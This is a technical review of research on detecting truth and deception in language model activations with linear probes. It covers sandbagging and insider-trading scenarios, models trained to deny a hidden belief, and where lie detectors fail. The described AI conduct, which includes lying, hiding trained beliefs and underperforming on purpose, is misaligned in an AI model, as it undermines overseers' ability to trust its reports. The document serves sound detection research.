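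Whether this matters depends on the detector's purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues want to flag the flat-earther's answer because users see the same false claim whatever the reason for it. Someone looking for a model that is hiding a goal would consider flagging that answer a false alarm.

### Linear probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained their probes on contrasts between honesty and deception instead of between true and false statements. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt three of them and describe the training data:

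- For the instructed-pairs probe, the model processes the same true scientific fact under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be dishonest. Logistic regression learns to tell the two runs apart from the activations at each token of the fact except the last five.
- The role-play probe uses simple scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The labels record whether the model's reply was honest.
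- The self-description probe uses only the difference between the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

The tests include the insider-trading and deliberate-underperformance ("sandbagging") scenarios that Ying and colleagues later reused. In one insider-trading task, the model decides whether to report that it used inside information, and in the other, someone asks it to confirm that it used none.

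Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe trained on prompted pairs caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%, according to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies. The drop suggests that the original threshold was too low, in which case the probe would also have raised more false alarms than reported.

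Even if a probe flags only 1% of honest replies, most of its alarms can be false when deception is rare. If 1,000 of a million replies are deceptive, a probe that catches 73.2% of them raises 732 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 7% of its alarms are correct. If it catches 96% of them, only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Such a probe could select replies for a closer look, but an alarm would be weak evidence of a lie.

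The instructed pairs also contain no false statements. The "dishonest" example is a true sentence after a request for dishonesty, like the first reply in the table above. A simple model shows what a direction fitted on such pairs might capture. Let τ again be the truth value of the reply and *c* what the context calls for, each +1 for truth and −1 for falsehood. Suppose that the activation is

*h* = μ + τ*t* + *cr* + τ*cm*

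where the vector *t* represents truth, *r* represents the request, and *m* represents whether the reply matches the request. Assume that the three are at right angles. In the instructed pairs τ is always +1, so the honest mean minus the dishonest mean is 2*r* + 2*m*, and truth drops out. On ordinary true and false statements *c* is always +1, and the mean difference is 2*t* + 2*m*. The honesty direction and the truth direction then share only *m*. If the three vectors have the same length, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.5.

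The model also predicts how a probe along *r* + *m* ranks answers in the tests by von Klinski and colleagues. The scores are for the instructed-pairs probe in Llama-3.3-70B. An AUROC above 0.5 means that true answers tend to rank above false ones.

| Test | Predicted order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| True answer from the ordinary assistant, false answer from a character | True above false | 0.862 |
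| Both answers placed after the character's prompt | False above true | 0.438 |
| Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers | False above true | 0.399 |
| The true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false one follows it | False above true | 0.170 |
| The prompt says that a character holds a false belief but doesn't ask the model to express it | True above false | 0.747 |

All five predictions have the right sign, though two of the scores are close to chance. When both answers follow the same prompt, the probe no longer ranks the true one higher, so the good result in the first row is due in large part to the difference between the prompts.

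But the training pairs alone do not determine the result. The probe from *Representation Engineering* uses almost the same pairs but a different fitting method, and von Klinski and colleagues read it at layer 34 instead of 22. It scored 0.824 when both answers followed the character's prompt, which the simple model does not predict. It scored 0.069 on the formatting test.

The role-play and self-description probes share a purpose but do not measure the same property. The role-play probe, trained on actual deceptive replies, scored 0.819 with the shared prompt and 0.393 on the formatting test. The self-description probe was the only earlier probe to rank true answers higher on the formatting test (0.956), but it scored 0.000 when a character held a false belief. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reversed its direction because that worked better in their experiments.

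### What an instruction to lie changes

A request to deceive might change only a model's answer, or it might also change the model's representation of truth. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested which happens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They asked each model to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One told the model to be honest and label the statement correctly, one told it to be deceptive and label the statement incorrectly, and a neutral prompt gave neither instruction.

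Llama labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Gemma's accuracy fell from 98% to 16%. Both models followed the deceptive prompt less consistently on negated statements, where Llama still labelled 32% correctly and Gemma 44%. By contrast, Mistral-7B still labelled 92% of the affirmative statements correctly under the deceptive prompt.

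Long and colleagues then trained probes at every layer to predict the answer the prompt called for, using the activation just before the model replied. In Llama, the better of their two probe types peaked at 84% accuracy under the honest prompt, 86% under the neutral prompt and 80% under the deceptive prompt. They infer that the middle layers keep the model's factual signal and later layers switch the answer.

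That explanation is plausible, but the probes cannot establish it. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt. When the prompt tells the model to lie, the answer it should give is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a truth probe turns it into a probe for that answer. A probe would therefore be accurate whether the activations contained the truth, the planned answer or both. The planned answer is a serious candidate because the probes read activations at the end of the prompt, where Marks and Tegmark found that activations directly encode the label the model is about to give.

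A better test would be to apply the probe fitted under the honest prompt to activations under the deceptive prompt, without refitting it. In the simple model, that probe points along *t* + *m*. Under the deceptive prompt, the gap between true and false statements along this direction is 2(|*t*|² − |*m*|²), which is positive if the truth component is larger than the component for matching the request, and negative if it is smaller.

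Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active features out of many thousands. For each prompt, they averaged the features over a data set. The averages for the honest and neutral prompts were close at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The average for the deceptive prompt differed sharply from the honest one, especially between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. A few features were active almost only under one kind of instruction.

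The shift also appeared for varied claims whose true and false examples did not separate in a two-dimensional plot, so it wasn't limited to templated sentences. But averaging over equal numbers of true and false statements removes τ*t* and τ*cm* from the simple model, leaving *cr*. This cancellation is only approximate, because features are not a linear function of activations. Still, the comparison mainly shows that the model's activations reflect a request to deceive, and it provides little evidence about whether the truth direction has flipped.

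### Choosing the components that transfer

Even if a probe has learned the wrong features of its training scenarios, the same data might contain better ones. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) They trained only on the role-playing scenarios of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and tested on the two insider-trading tasks and sandbagging. After they removed ambiguous replies, the training set had 172 deceptive replies and 59 honest ones.

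They applied principal component analysis to the training activations and kept the 100 components with the most variance. A probe trained on labelled target data within this space had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained enough information to classify the target data. Probes trained on the full role-playing activations did worse, especially on the insider-trading report and sandbagging.

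Yoo and Skapars searched for the components that would have helped by starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that most improved AUROC on the target task. They always fitted the probe's weights on role-playing data, used target labels only to choose components, and tested the probe on held-out target examples. The search stopped when no addition improved AUROC by more than 0.001, after 8 to 15 components on average. The resulting probe performed nearly as well on the insider-trading report and sandbagging as one trained on the target data.

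Simpler rules did not find these components. Choosing the same number of components by highest variance worked only on the insider-trading confirmation task, where the ordinary probe already scored 0.874. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-playing probe did no better than using all the activations. Even with the components most useful to a probe trained on sandbagging, a probe whose weights came from role-playing data did worse than chance on sandbagging.

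Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without any target data. For each component, they gave another language model, GPT-5-mini, the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to give low ratings to differences in vocabulary or task-specific phrasing. No component scored above 6, and they built a new probe in the space of the 19 components that scored 6 in two separate runs.

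| Target task | All activations | 19 components chosen by the judge | Components chosen with target labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The share is the judge's improvement divided by the improvement from using target labels. For the report task it is (0.881 − 0.706)/(0.929 − 0.706), or 78%. In this comparison, the search's result stands in for the best possible choice, but adding components one at a time can miss a better combination.

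According to the judge's descriptions, component 62, which the search selected for both the report and sandbagging, separates denying or deflecting from giving details, and component 86 concerns hedging and defensive wording. These ways of speaking may well carry over between scenarios, but an honest person can also deny an accusation, so a component that transfers need not represent honesty.

The ratings were not very consistent either. The judge gave a 6 to one component that contrasted denial with admission and a 3 to another with much the same description. It also gave a 3 to component 9, which the search had selected for two tasks but which seemed to separate talk of medical leave from talk of projects.

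Logistic regression combines the 8 to 15 components into one direction, so their number doesn't measure how many dimensions honesty has. The study shows that, for each target, the role-playing data contain a single direction that works better. The search chose entirely different components for the two insider-trading tasks, even though both belong to the same scenario. This need not mean that the model represents deception differently in each task, since many sets of components might work about equally well.

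### Extra dimensions or mixed-in features

These failures may mean that honesty has dimensions of its own. A model might represent an intent to deceive separately from whether a statement is false. Alternatively, the probes may mix a representation of truth with other features of the training scenarios, such as a request to deceive, obedience or evasive wording.

Most of the failures described here look like the result of mixing honesty with other features. Yoo and Skapars improved transfer by discarding components, without adding examples of deception. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested a probe by Cundy and Gleave that was trained on honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts. It scored 0.906 when the prompts differed and 0.901 when they were the same, as one would expect if its training had removed the effect of the prompt. But it scored 0.032 on the formatting test, so its direction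 still mixed honesty with obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues' improved probe avoids that problem with a single direction, but its labels measure truth, so its success doesn't rule out a separate representation of intent.

Lies that a model learned in training are harder to interpret. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to act on a hidden belief and deny it. One version treats every user as a woman. For example, it translates "I was very pleased" into French with the feminine "contente", but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The prompt contains no request to lie, and the control questions are about things the model has no reason to hide, such as the user's age.

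Detection of prompted lies generally improved with model capability across 31 models, but detection of trained lies was much worse. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies, for which guessing gives 0.5. Three detectors that did not read the models' written reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies. On trained lies, the two older detectors, including the Goldowsky-Dill probe, fell to 0.50 and 0.52, while a new probe that uses the model's answer to a follow-up question about lying fell to 0.65.

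Both interpretations could explain this result. The probe may detect requests to deceive, which were absent here, or it may capture one dimension of honesty while trained concealment uses another. Researchers could distinguish between these by fitting a single direction to both prompted and trained lies, with matched honest replies, and testing it on kinds of lie left out of the fit. Success would favour the explanation that the original probe mixed honesty with requests to deceive. If no single direction worked but two directions fitted to the same data did, that would be evidence for an extra dimension.

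Varying the listener would test for intent more directly. A model could make the same false statement to someone who knows that it is fiction and to someone who will act on it. A direction for truth should give the two cases similar scores, while a direction for intent to mislead should separate them, even in new scenarios. Smith and colleagues recommend similar prompts to establish whether behaviour is strategic. A model that lies to achieve something should change its behaviour if it is told that the listener already knows the truth, whereas a conditioned response might continue. Researchers could also use characters who have strong reasons to deceive but answer truthfully, since a probe that flags them is detecting the scenario rather than deception.

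All these tests require knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection. They relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, so their tests cover only lies that can be detected from that reasoning. This is partly why a language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies.

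## How to count the dimensions a model uses

If honesty has its own dimensions, we should be able to count them. Published counts for truth and correctness range from one to more than thirty, depending on the method. The methods count different things, such as the ways true and false statements differ across data sets, or the coordinates a classifier needs. Neither number has to match the number of dimensions that later layers of the model use, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

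| Method | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of class means | Ways in which the true-false difference varies across data sets | Whether the model uses them |
| Intrinsic dimension | Independent ways in which activations vary near a typical point | Which of them concern truth |
| Probe accuracy with more dimensions | Coordinates that help a classifier trained on a limited sample | Whether each coordinate carries truth |
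| Repeated erasure | Rounds of removal before linear classifiers fail | How many dimensions held the information |
| Steering | Directions along which a push changes the output | Whether these directions act separately |
| Distributed alignment search | The smallest part of an activation that carries an answer from one input to another | Whether other kinds of input need more |

### Variation across data sets and within one

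Bürger and colleagues found two large components in the class means of twelve data sets. Their method can reveal a direction that several data sets share but a single fit would miss. But the size of a component depends on which data sets the researchers include. Suppose t_G and t_P are equally long and at right angles. With six affirmative and six negated data sets, each component explains half the variance. With eleven affirmative sets and one negated set, the shares are 92% and 8%, and a researcher might dismiss the second component as noise even though the model is the same.

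Intrinsic dimension describes the activations without using labels. The usual estimator measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, multiplies it by four on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by eight in a solid. If *T*ⱼ is the distance from the point to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is the inverse of the average of ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ⱼ) over the *k* − 1 neighbours closer than the *k*-th.

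*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this estimator to language models reading correct and incorrect answers. The estimate fell from 20–55 dimensions in early layers to 8–12 at the layer where a probe worked best. These figures include variation in topic and wording, so they do not show how many dimensions concern correctness. If correct and incorrect answers formed two separate clouds, the estimate would be about the same however far apart the clouds were. When used to detect correct answers, intrinsic dimension had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58.

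### Adding dimensions to a probe

Cho and colleagues also counted dimensions using labels. They took the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and recorded the activation at the last token of each answer in eleven models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters.

*The Confidence Manifold* reduced the activations to at most 32 coordinates with partial least squares. This method finds the direction along which the activations covary most with the label, then repeats the search in what remains. Probes were then trained on the first coordinate, on the first two, and so on up to all 32. In every model, the AUROC peaked at between 2 and 8 dimensions and then fell. An earlier version of the abstract reported a range of 3 to 8 across nine models. The two models added since then both peak at 2.

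| Model | AUROC with 1 dimension | Highest AUROC | AUROC with 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3 dimensions) | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.896 (5 dimensions) | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 (2 dimensions) | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (2 dimensions) | 0.939 |

The first dimension does most of the work. Across the eleven models, the others together add between 0.024 and 0.068.

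Even that gain does not show that correctness has several dimensions, because a linear probe on five coordinates still combines them into one direction. In the earlier example of truth and formality, a statement sits at (*t* + *f*, *f*), where *t* is +1 for true and −1 for false, and *f* is +1 or −1 equally often among true and false statements. The first coordinate from partial least squares is the mean difference, which gives the score *t* + *f* and an AUROC of 0.875. With a second coordinate, the probe can subtract *f* and reach an AUROC of 1. The count would therefore be two, although truth moves the activation along only one direction and the second coordinate by itself carries no information about truth.

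The fall beyond the peak could occur even if correctness were spread over many directions, because on a limited sample a coordinate with a weak but real signal can add more estimation error than information. Cho and colleagues consider the fall informative because extra directions should do no harm in that case, but this is true only with unlimited data. The peak also moved when they changed the procedure. In a separate test on Qwen2-7B, it was at 12 dimensions for TruthfulQA instead of 5, and at 3, 5 and 2 for three other data sets. AUROC differed by only 0.011 between 5 and 12 dimensions, so neither figure is precise.

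### Facts that the model does not know

Vicidomini argues that the number of dimensions depends on what the model knows, with the truth of a familiar fact stored mostly along one direction and the weaker signal for an unfamiliar fact spread over many. The evidence is a comparison in Qwen2.5-1.5B between a full linear probe and a single axis, the dominant direction in the differences between activations for true and false sentences.

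| Data | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs about common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of often obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

To estimate the model's knowledge, Vicidomini had it complete 200 CounterFact prompts, and it completed 64 correctly. But the gap on CounterFact is only 0.011 wider than on common facts. The large gap appears when two kinds of data are mixed, and Vicidomini attributes it to the variety of the material.

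The gap measures how much worse the dominant direction is than the best one. It doesn't count dimensions either, because the full probe is also a single direction. In the formality example, the mean difference scores 0.875 and the best probe scores 1, so the gap is 0.125 even though truth has one dimension.

Vicidomini also compared 14 models and reports that, within each family, the gap narrows as the model's knowledge increases. The figures fit this for the two Llama models and most of the Qwen models. But the gap widens slightly from the smallest Qwen model to the next, which has more knowledge, and from the smaller Granite model to the larger. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had slightly less knowledge than the base version (34% against 36%) but a much smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098).

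The idea may still be right. Vicidomini measured the share of known facts for each model as a whole, so differences between models and data sets could explain the results. A better test would split CounterFact into facts that a given model knows and facts it doesn't, with the same kinds of question in both groups.

### Separate directions for "true" and "false"

On a single truth axis, falsehood is the opposite of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* by adding statements that are neither true nor false. These statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", use invented names that a model could not have learned about. They mixed them with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

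Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's preferred probe, sAwMIL, uses every token in a statement. It learns one direction that separates "true" from everything else, another for "false" and a third for "neither". If truth and falsehood were opposites, the first two directions would have a cosine similarity of −1, but they were much less opposed than that. The researchers summarise the result as an effective rank, which is 1 for two vectors on the same line and 2 for two equally long vectors at right angles. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for a simpler probe that uses only the last token.

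A rank near 2 could come from the third class rather than from a second truth dimension. Suppose that true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and statements about invented names (0, √3), and that the second coordinate might reflect only that the names are unfamiliar. The "true" direction, which points from the average of the other two classes to the true class, is then (1.5, −√3/2), and the "false" direction is (−1.5, −√3/2). Their cosine similarity is −0.5. Under the usual definition of effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, the two directions have a rank of 1.93, even though true and false statements differ along only one axis.

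sAwMIL may also bring the two directions closer because its negative examples include tokens that come before the claim is complete, such as "The city of Riga is in". Both the "true" and the "false" direction then have a reason to include a signal that the claim is complete. That could be why the probe that uses only last tokens has a lower effective rank.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show that a classifier needs more than one axis to recognise statements that a model cannot judge. When they steered the models, their "true" direction affected the probability of correct completions, relative to random ones, more than the mean difference did. But they did not steer along the "false" direction, so it is unclear whether it has a separate effect.

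### Why erasure does not bound the dimension

For two classes in one data set, removing a single direction, the difference between the class means, is always enough to defeat linear probes, however many dimensions hold the information. Researchers therefore can't count those dimensions by removing directions one at a time until no linear probe can recover the label. The proof in *LEACE* starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. Under a convex loss, its average loss is therefore at least as high as if every activation sat at its class mean, so it can't beat a constant guess when the means are equal. The converse also holds, so some linear predictor beats a constant guess if the means differ at all.

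Nullspace projection instead removes the classifier's direction. If that direction is at an angle θ to the mean difference, a fraction sin θ of the mean difference remains. The table shows both methods on the formality example, where the mean difference points along (1, 0) and the best classifier along (1, −1).

| Statement | Activation | After removing the mean difference | After one round of nullspace projection |
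|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| True, informal | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| False, formal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| False, informal | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

Removing the mean difference makes true and false statements of the same formality identical. After one round of nullspace projection, true statements still have higher values than false ones of the same formality, and a new probe has an AUROC of 0.75. A second round removes the remaining difference. Counting rounds would therefore give two dimensions for a model that stores truth in one.

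The count can also be too low. For example, a model might store truth twice, as the coordinates (*t* + *e*₁, *t* + *e*₂), where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are small, independent errors of equal size, and different later layers might read the two copies. The mean difference and the best classifier both point along (1, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves only the difference between the errors, which carries no information about truth, so either method counts one dimension, although the model uses two.

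This gap between the two methods also appears in real activations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared them on word vectors labelled masculine, feminine or neutral. Nullspace projection needed 10 to 15 rounds to stop linear classifiers from predicting the labels. Two projections based on the class means were enough, which is the most that three classes can require. They left a classifier with 34.1% accuracy, close to the one-third expected from guessing.

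Ravfogel and colleagues said that projection must be repeated because several directions can each partly capture a concept. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute the need to the classifier, a support vector machine, whose direction depends mainly on the points nearest the boundary and so can be far from the difference between the class means. They also found that some side effects of the extra rounds of projection, including better agreement with human ratings of word similarity, appeared after random projections too. Many of the directions removed in later rounds may therefore have little to do with gender.

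Cho and colleagues found a larger gap for correctness. Removing one well-chosen direction reduced the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models, but after 32 rounds of nullspace projection, probes still reached 0.58 in GPT-2 and 0.75 in Qwen2-7B. Someone counting rounds would conclude that correctness has more than 32 dimensions. The count may be this high because the samples were small. Qwen2-7B has 3,584 dimensions, and Cho and colleagues had no more than about 1,300 examples per data set. With so few examples, a classifier can usually separate the training data even if the labels are random, so its direction may mostly fit noise. If each classifier's direction were 80 degrees away from what remained of the mean difference, 61% of its length would be left after 32 rounds.

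The number of directions that Ying and colleagues removed at each stage is therefore not a count of the dimensions of truth. Their finding that some directions work as classifiers in several domains and others in only one doesn't depend on that number.

### Steering and truth cones

Cho and colleagues also added and subtracted their correctness direction in Qwen2-7B-Instruct as it answered TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 61% at the strongest push away from correctness and 52% at the strongest push towards it, a difference of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one point, whether or not they were chosen to be at right angles to the learned direction.

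The controls suggest that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but they can't rule out a second direction that also affects correctness. A random vector in 3,584 dimensions has almost no overlap with any particular direction, so it would probably miss a second one.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for such directions deliberately, using a method developed by other researchers for refusal. A *k*-dimensional truth cone consists of all combinations λ₁*v*₁ + … + λₖ*v*ₖ of perpendicular unit vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₖ in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Unlike a subspace, a cone excludes the opposite of each vector it contains, because every direction in it should push the model towards treating a statement as true.

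Yu and colleagues asked Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, elements and animals. They trained the vectors to meet three conditions:

- Adding a vector to the activations for a false statement should make the model answer "Yes".
- Projecting it out of the activations for a true statement, at every layer and token, should make the model answer "No".
- Its removal should hardly change the model's responses to ordinary instructions.

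They then drew 64 random combinations from each cone and tested whether removing them changed correct answers into incorrect ones. The table gives the average percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
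| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that at least five dimensions causally affect truth judgements in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. However, a five-dimensional cone can affect these judgements even if the model uses only one dimension. Suppose that later layers use only the direction *r*. One can always choose five mutually perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *r*. Adding any combination of them with non-negative weights moves the activation towards "true" along *r*.

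Removal is a harder test for this explanation. If an activation lies entirely along *r*, projecting out one of the five vectors removes only a fifth of it, which might not change the answer. But projection also removes any component that all activations share along that vector, so it acts partly as a fixed push. Yu and colleagues removed each vector at every layer, so these pushes could add up.

The cone may also represent agreement instead of truth. A direction that makes the model more likely to answer "Yes" would pass both tests, since the first requires a change to "Yes" and the second a change to "No". Using "true" and "false" as the answers gave similar results, but those words also express agreement and disagreement. Asking whether a statement is false would distinguish truth from agreement, because the correct answer for a false statement would then be "Yes".

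Yu and colleagues suggest that the additional vectors may represent certainty or features of particular domains. They report that only the first vector of each cone overlaps with the mean difference, with a cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B. The others have similarities of around 10⁻⁹. Unrelated vectors in a space of that size would typically have similarities much further from zero, so the search procedure probably made these vectors perpendicular to the mean difference. The near-zero values are therefore not independent evidence of extra truth dimensions.

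### Exchanging part of an activation

Distributed alignment search tests how much of an activation is needed to carry an answer from one input to another:

1. Choose a base input and a source input that should produce different answers, such as a false statement and a true one.
2. Choose *k* directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and make them the columns of a matrix *R*.
3. Replace the base activation *h*_b with *h*_b + *RR*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b), where *h*_s is the source activation. This exchanges the part of the activation along the *k* directions and leaves the rest unchanged.
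4. Adjust *R* over many pairs until the base input produces the source's answer as often as possible.
5. Repeat with different values of *k*.

The smallest *k* that works is an estimate of the causal rank. Cho and colleagues argue that, of the three interventions they used, only the one that varies *k* can bound the rank. Steering tests a single direction, and erasing one direction can succeed whether the mechanism has one dimension or eight. Their argument is sound, but the bound holds only for the inputs tested.

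Suppose that true and false affirmative statements sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and true and false negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Later layers add the two coordinates for affirmative statements and subtract the second from the first for negated ones, and a positive result means "true". If we test only affirmative statements, swapping the component along (1, 1) between a true statement and a false one is enough to switch the results, so the rank appears to be one.

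No single direction works for both kinds of statement. Suppose the direction is (cos φ, sin φ). Exchanging the component along it between a false and a true affirmative statement changes the sum of the false statement's coordinates from −2 to 2 sin 2φ. For negated statements, the same exchange changes the difference between the coordinates from −2 to −2 sin 2φ. These new values can't both be positive, so the model needs two dimensions. If later layers instead used only the first coordinate for both kinds of statement, exchanging that coordinate would always be enough. Running the test on affirmative and negated statements together could therefore help to decide whether a model uses the second direction that Bürger and colleagues found or merely contains it.

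Cho and colleagues ran the search on five models. They report a peak at between one and five dimensions and conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five. But they applied the search to stored activations and trained *R* to change a classifier's prediction, without running the rest of the model. The experiment therefore bounds how many dimensions the classifier needs, but does not show what the model uses to produce an answer.

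The scores do not require more than one dimension either.

| Model | AUROC with 1 dimension | Highest AUROC | AUROC with 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5 dimensions) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1 dimension) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (3 dimensions) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3 dimensions) | 0.917 at 16, 0.906 at 32 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3 dimensions) | 0.894 |

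Using more than one dimension adds at most 0.011. The drop at 32 dimensions is probably due to overfitting, because 32 directions can include the five that worked best. A stronger experiment would make the exchange inside the running model and report how often the model's answer changes.

### Extra dimensions as other features of the data

Each count above one could reflect other features correlated with truth in the data. In the examples above, formality and unfamiliar names raise the count without adding a dimension to truth. Cho and colleagues checked for some alternatives. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.54. When they added opening phrases such as "Simply put" to answers to new questions, a probe trained on the original answers scored 0.926. These checks make it unlikely that the probe as a whole detects length or an opening phrase. But they don't test each dimension separately,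 and Cho and colleagues say they cannot identify what the individual dimensions represent.

Cho and colleagues' transfer results also suggest that a direction fitted on one data set includes features specific to it. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions. When probes were instead trained on several data sets and tested on a different one, the range rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, but the three GPT-2 models barely improved. The higher scores are fairly good evidence for a shared direction, since the probes were not fitted to the test data.

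The shared direction scores lower than probes trained on each of the three data sets. In Llama-3.2-1B, it averaged 0.73, while the separate probes averaged about 0.87. In Qwen2-7B, the gap was much smaller, 0.91 against 0.93. The gap could come from a kind of truth specific to each data set or from a quirk of its wrong answers.

Researchers can separate these explanations by breaking the correlation. For invented names, they could state in the prompt that Staakess is in Marbate, then add a true or false claim about it. The names would still be unfamiliar, but the model could judge the claim from the prompt. If the second dimension still separated these statements from ordinary true and false ones, it would probably represent unfamiliarity. If the statements moved to the positions of ordinary true and false ones, the dimension would more likely represent the lack of a truth value.

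The strongest evidence for a second direction comes from affirmative and negated statements, because Bürger and colleagues tested both directions on new topics. Even there, the second direction may represent association instead of truth. Higher counts have weaker support, and none comes from swapping activations inside a running model.

A reliable count for correctness might not apply to honesty, because most of these experiments use statements or answers that researchers supply. The subspace that Cho and colleagues found in Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.957 for supplied answers to multiple-choice questions, but only 0.688 for answers the model chose itself.

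## Whether the direction that detects best also steers best

A classifier can need dimensions that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a single direction may predict well whether an answer is true or honest, yet have little effect when researchers push activations along it. In LLaMA-2-13B, for example, Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression direction classified statements about as well as the mean-difference direction but steered the model much less, perhaps partly because of how they scaled the pushes. Later work that controls for the size of the push also finds that the best direction for detecting differs from the best direction for steering.

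### A probe's weights and the pattern of activation

The probe weights that best separate two classes can differ from the pattern of activation that distinguishes them. In the earlier example of truth and formality, where a statement's activations are (*t* + *f*, *f*), the mean difference points along (1, 0), but the best probe points along (1, −1) because it has to subtract formality.

The difference matters when a researcher adds the vector to an activation. A false, formal statement sits at (0, 1). Adding (2, 0) moves it to (2, 1), the position of a true, formal statement. Adding (1, −1) moves it to (1, 0), the position of a true statement halfway between formal and informal. Adding the probe's direction therefore changes formality as well as truth, and the change in formality may disturb the output.

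Sadeghi and Becker take this distinction from work on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues (2014), who recover the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, that matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the weights (1, −1) give the pattern (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker show that the linear discriminant's pattern always points along the mean difference.

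Neither the mean difference nor the probe's direction shows what the later layers use. Suppose the mean difference points along (1, 0), the probe's direction points along (1, −1), and the later layers respond to an activation *h* through the score *r·h*, for some vector *r*. If *r* is (1, 0), a push of length 1 changes the score by 1 along the mean difference and by only 0.71 along the probe's direction. If *r* is (1, −1), the probe's direction has the larger effect, changing the score by 1.41 while the mean difference still changes it by 1. If *r* is (0, 0), neither push has any effect, although both directions classify statements exactly as well as before. The labelled data determine the probe and the mean difference but contain no information about *r*, so researchers have to intervene on the activations to learn about it.

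### Steering compared at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference, which they get by adding λ to the diagonal of the within-class covariance Σ:

(Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where *I* is the identity matrix. In the example, this gives a direction along (1 + λ, −1), which turns towards the mean difference as λ grows. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, so that they can compare models whose activations differ greatly in size.

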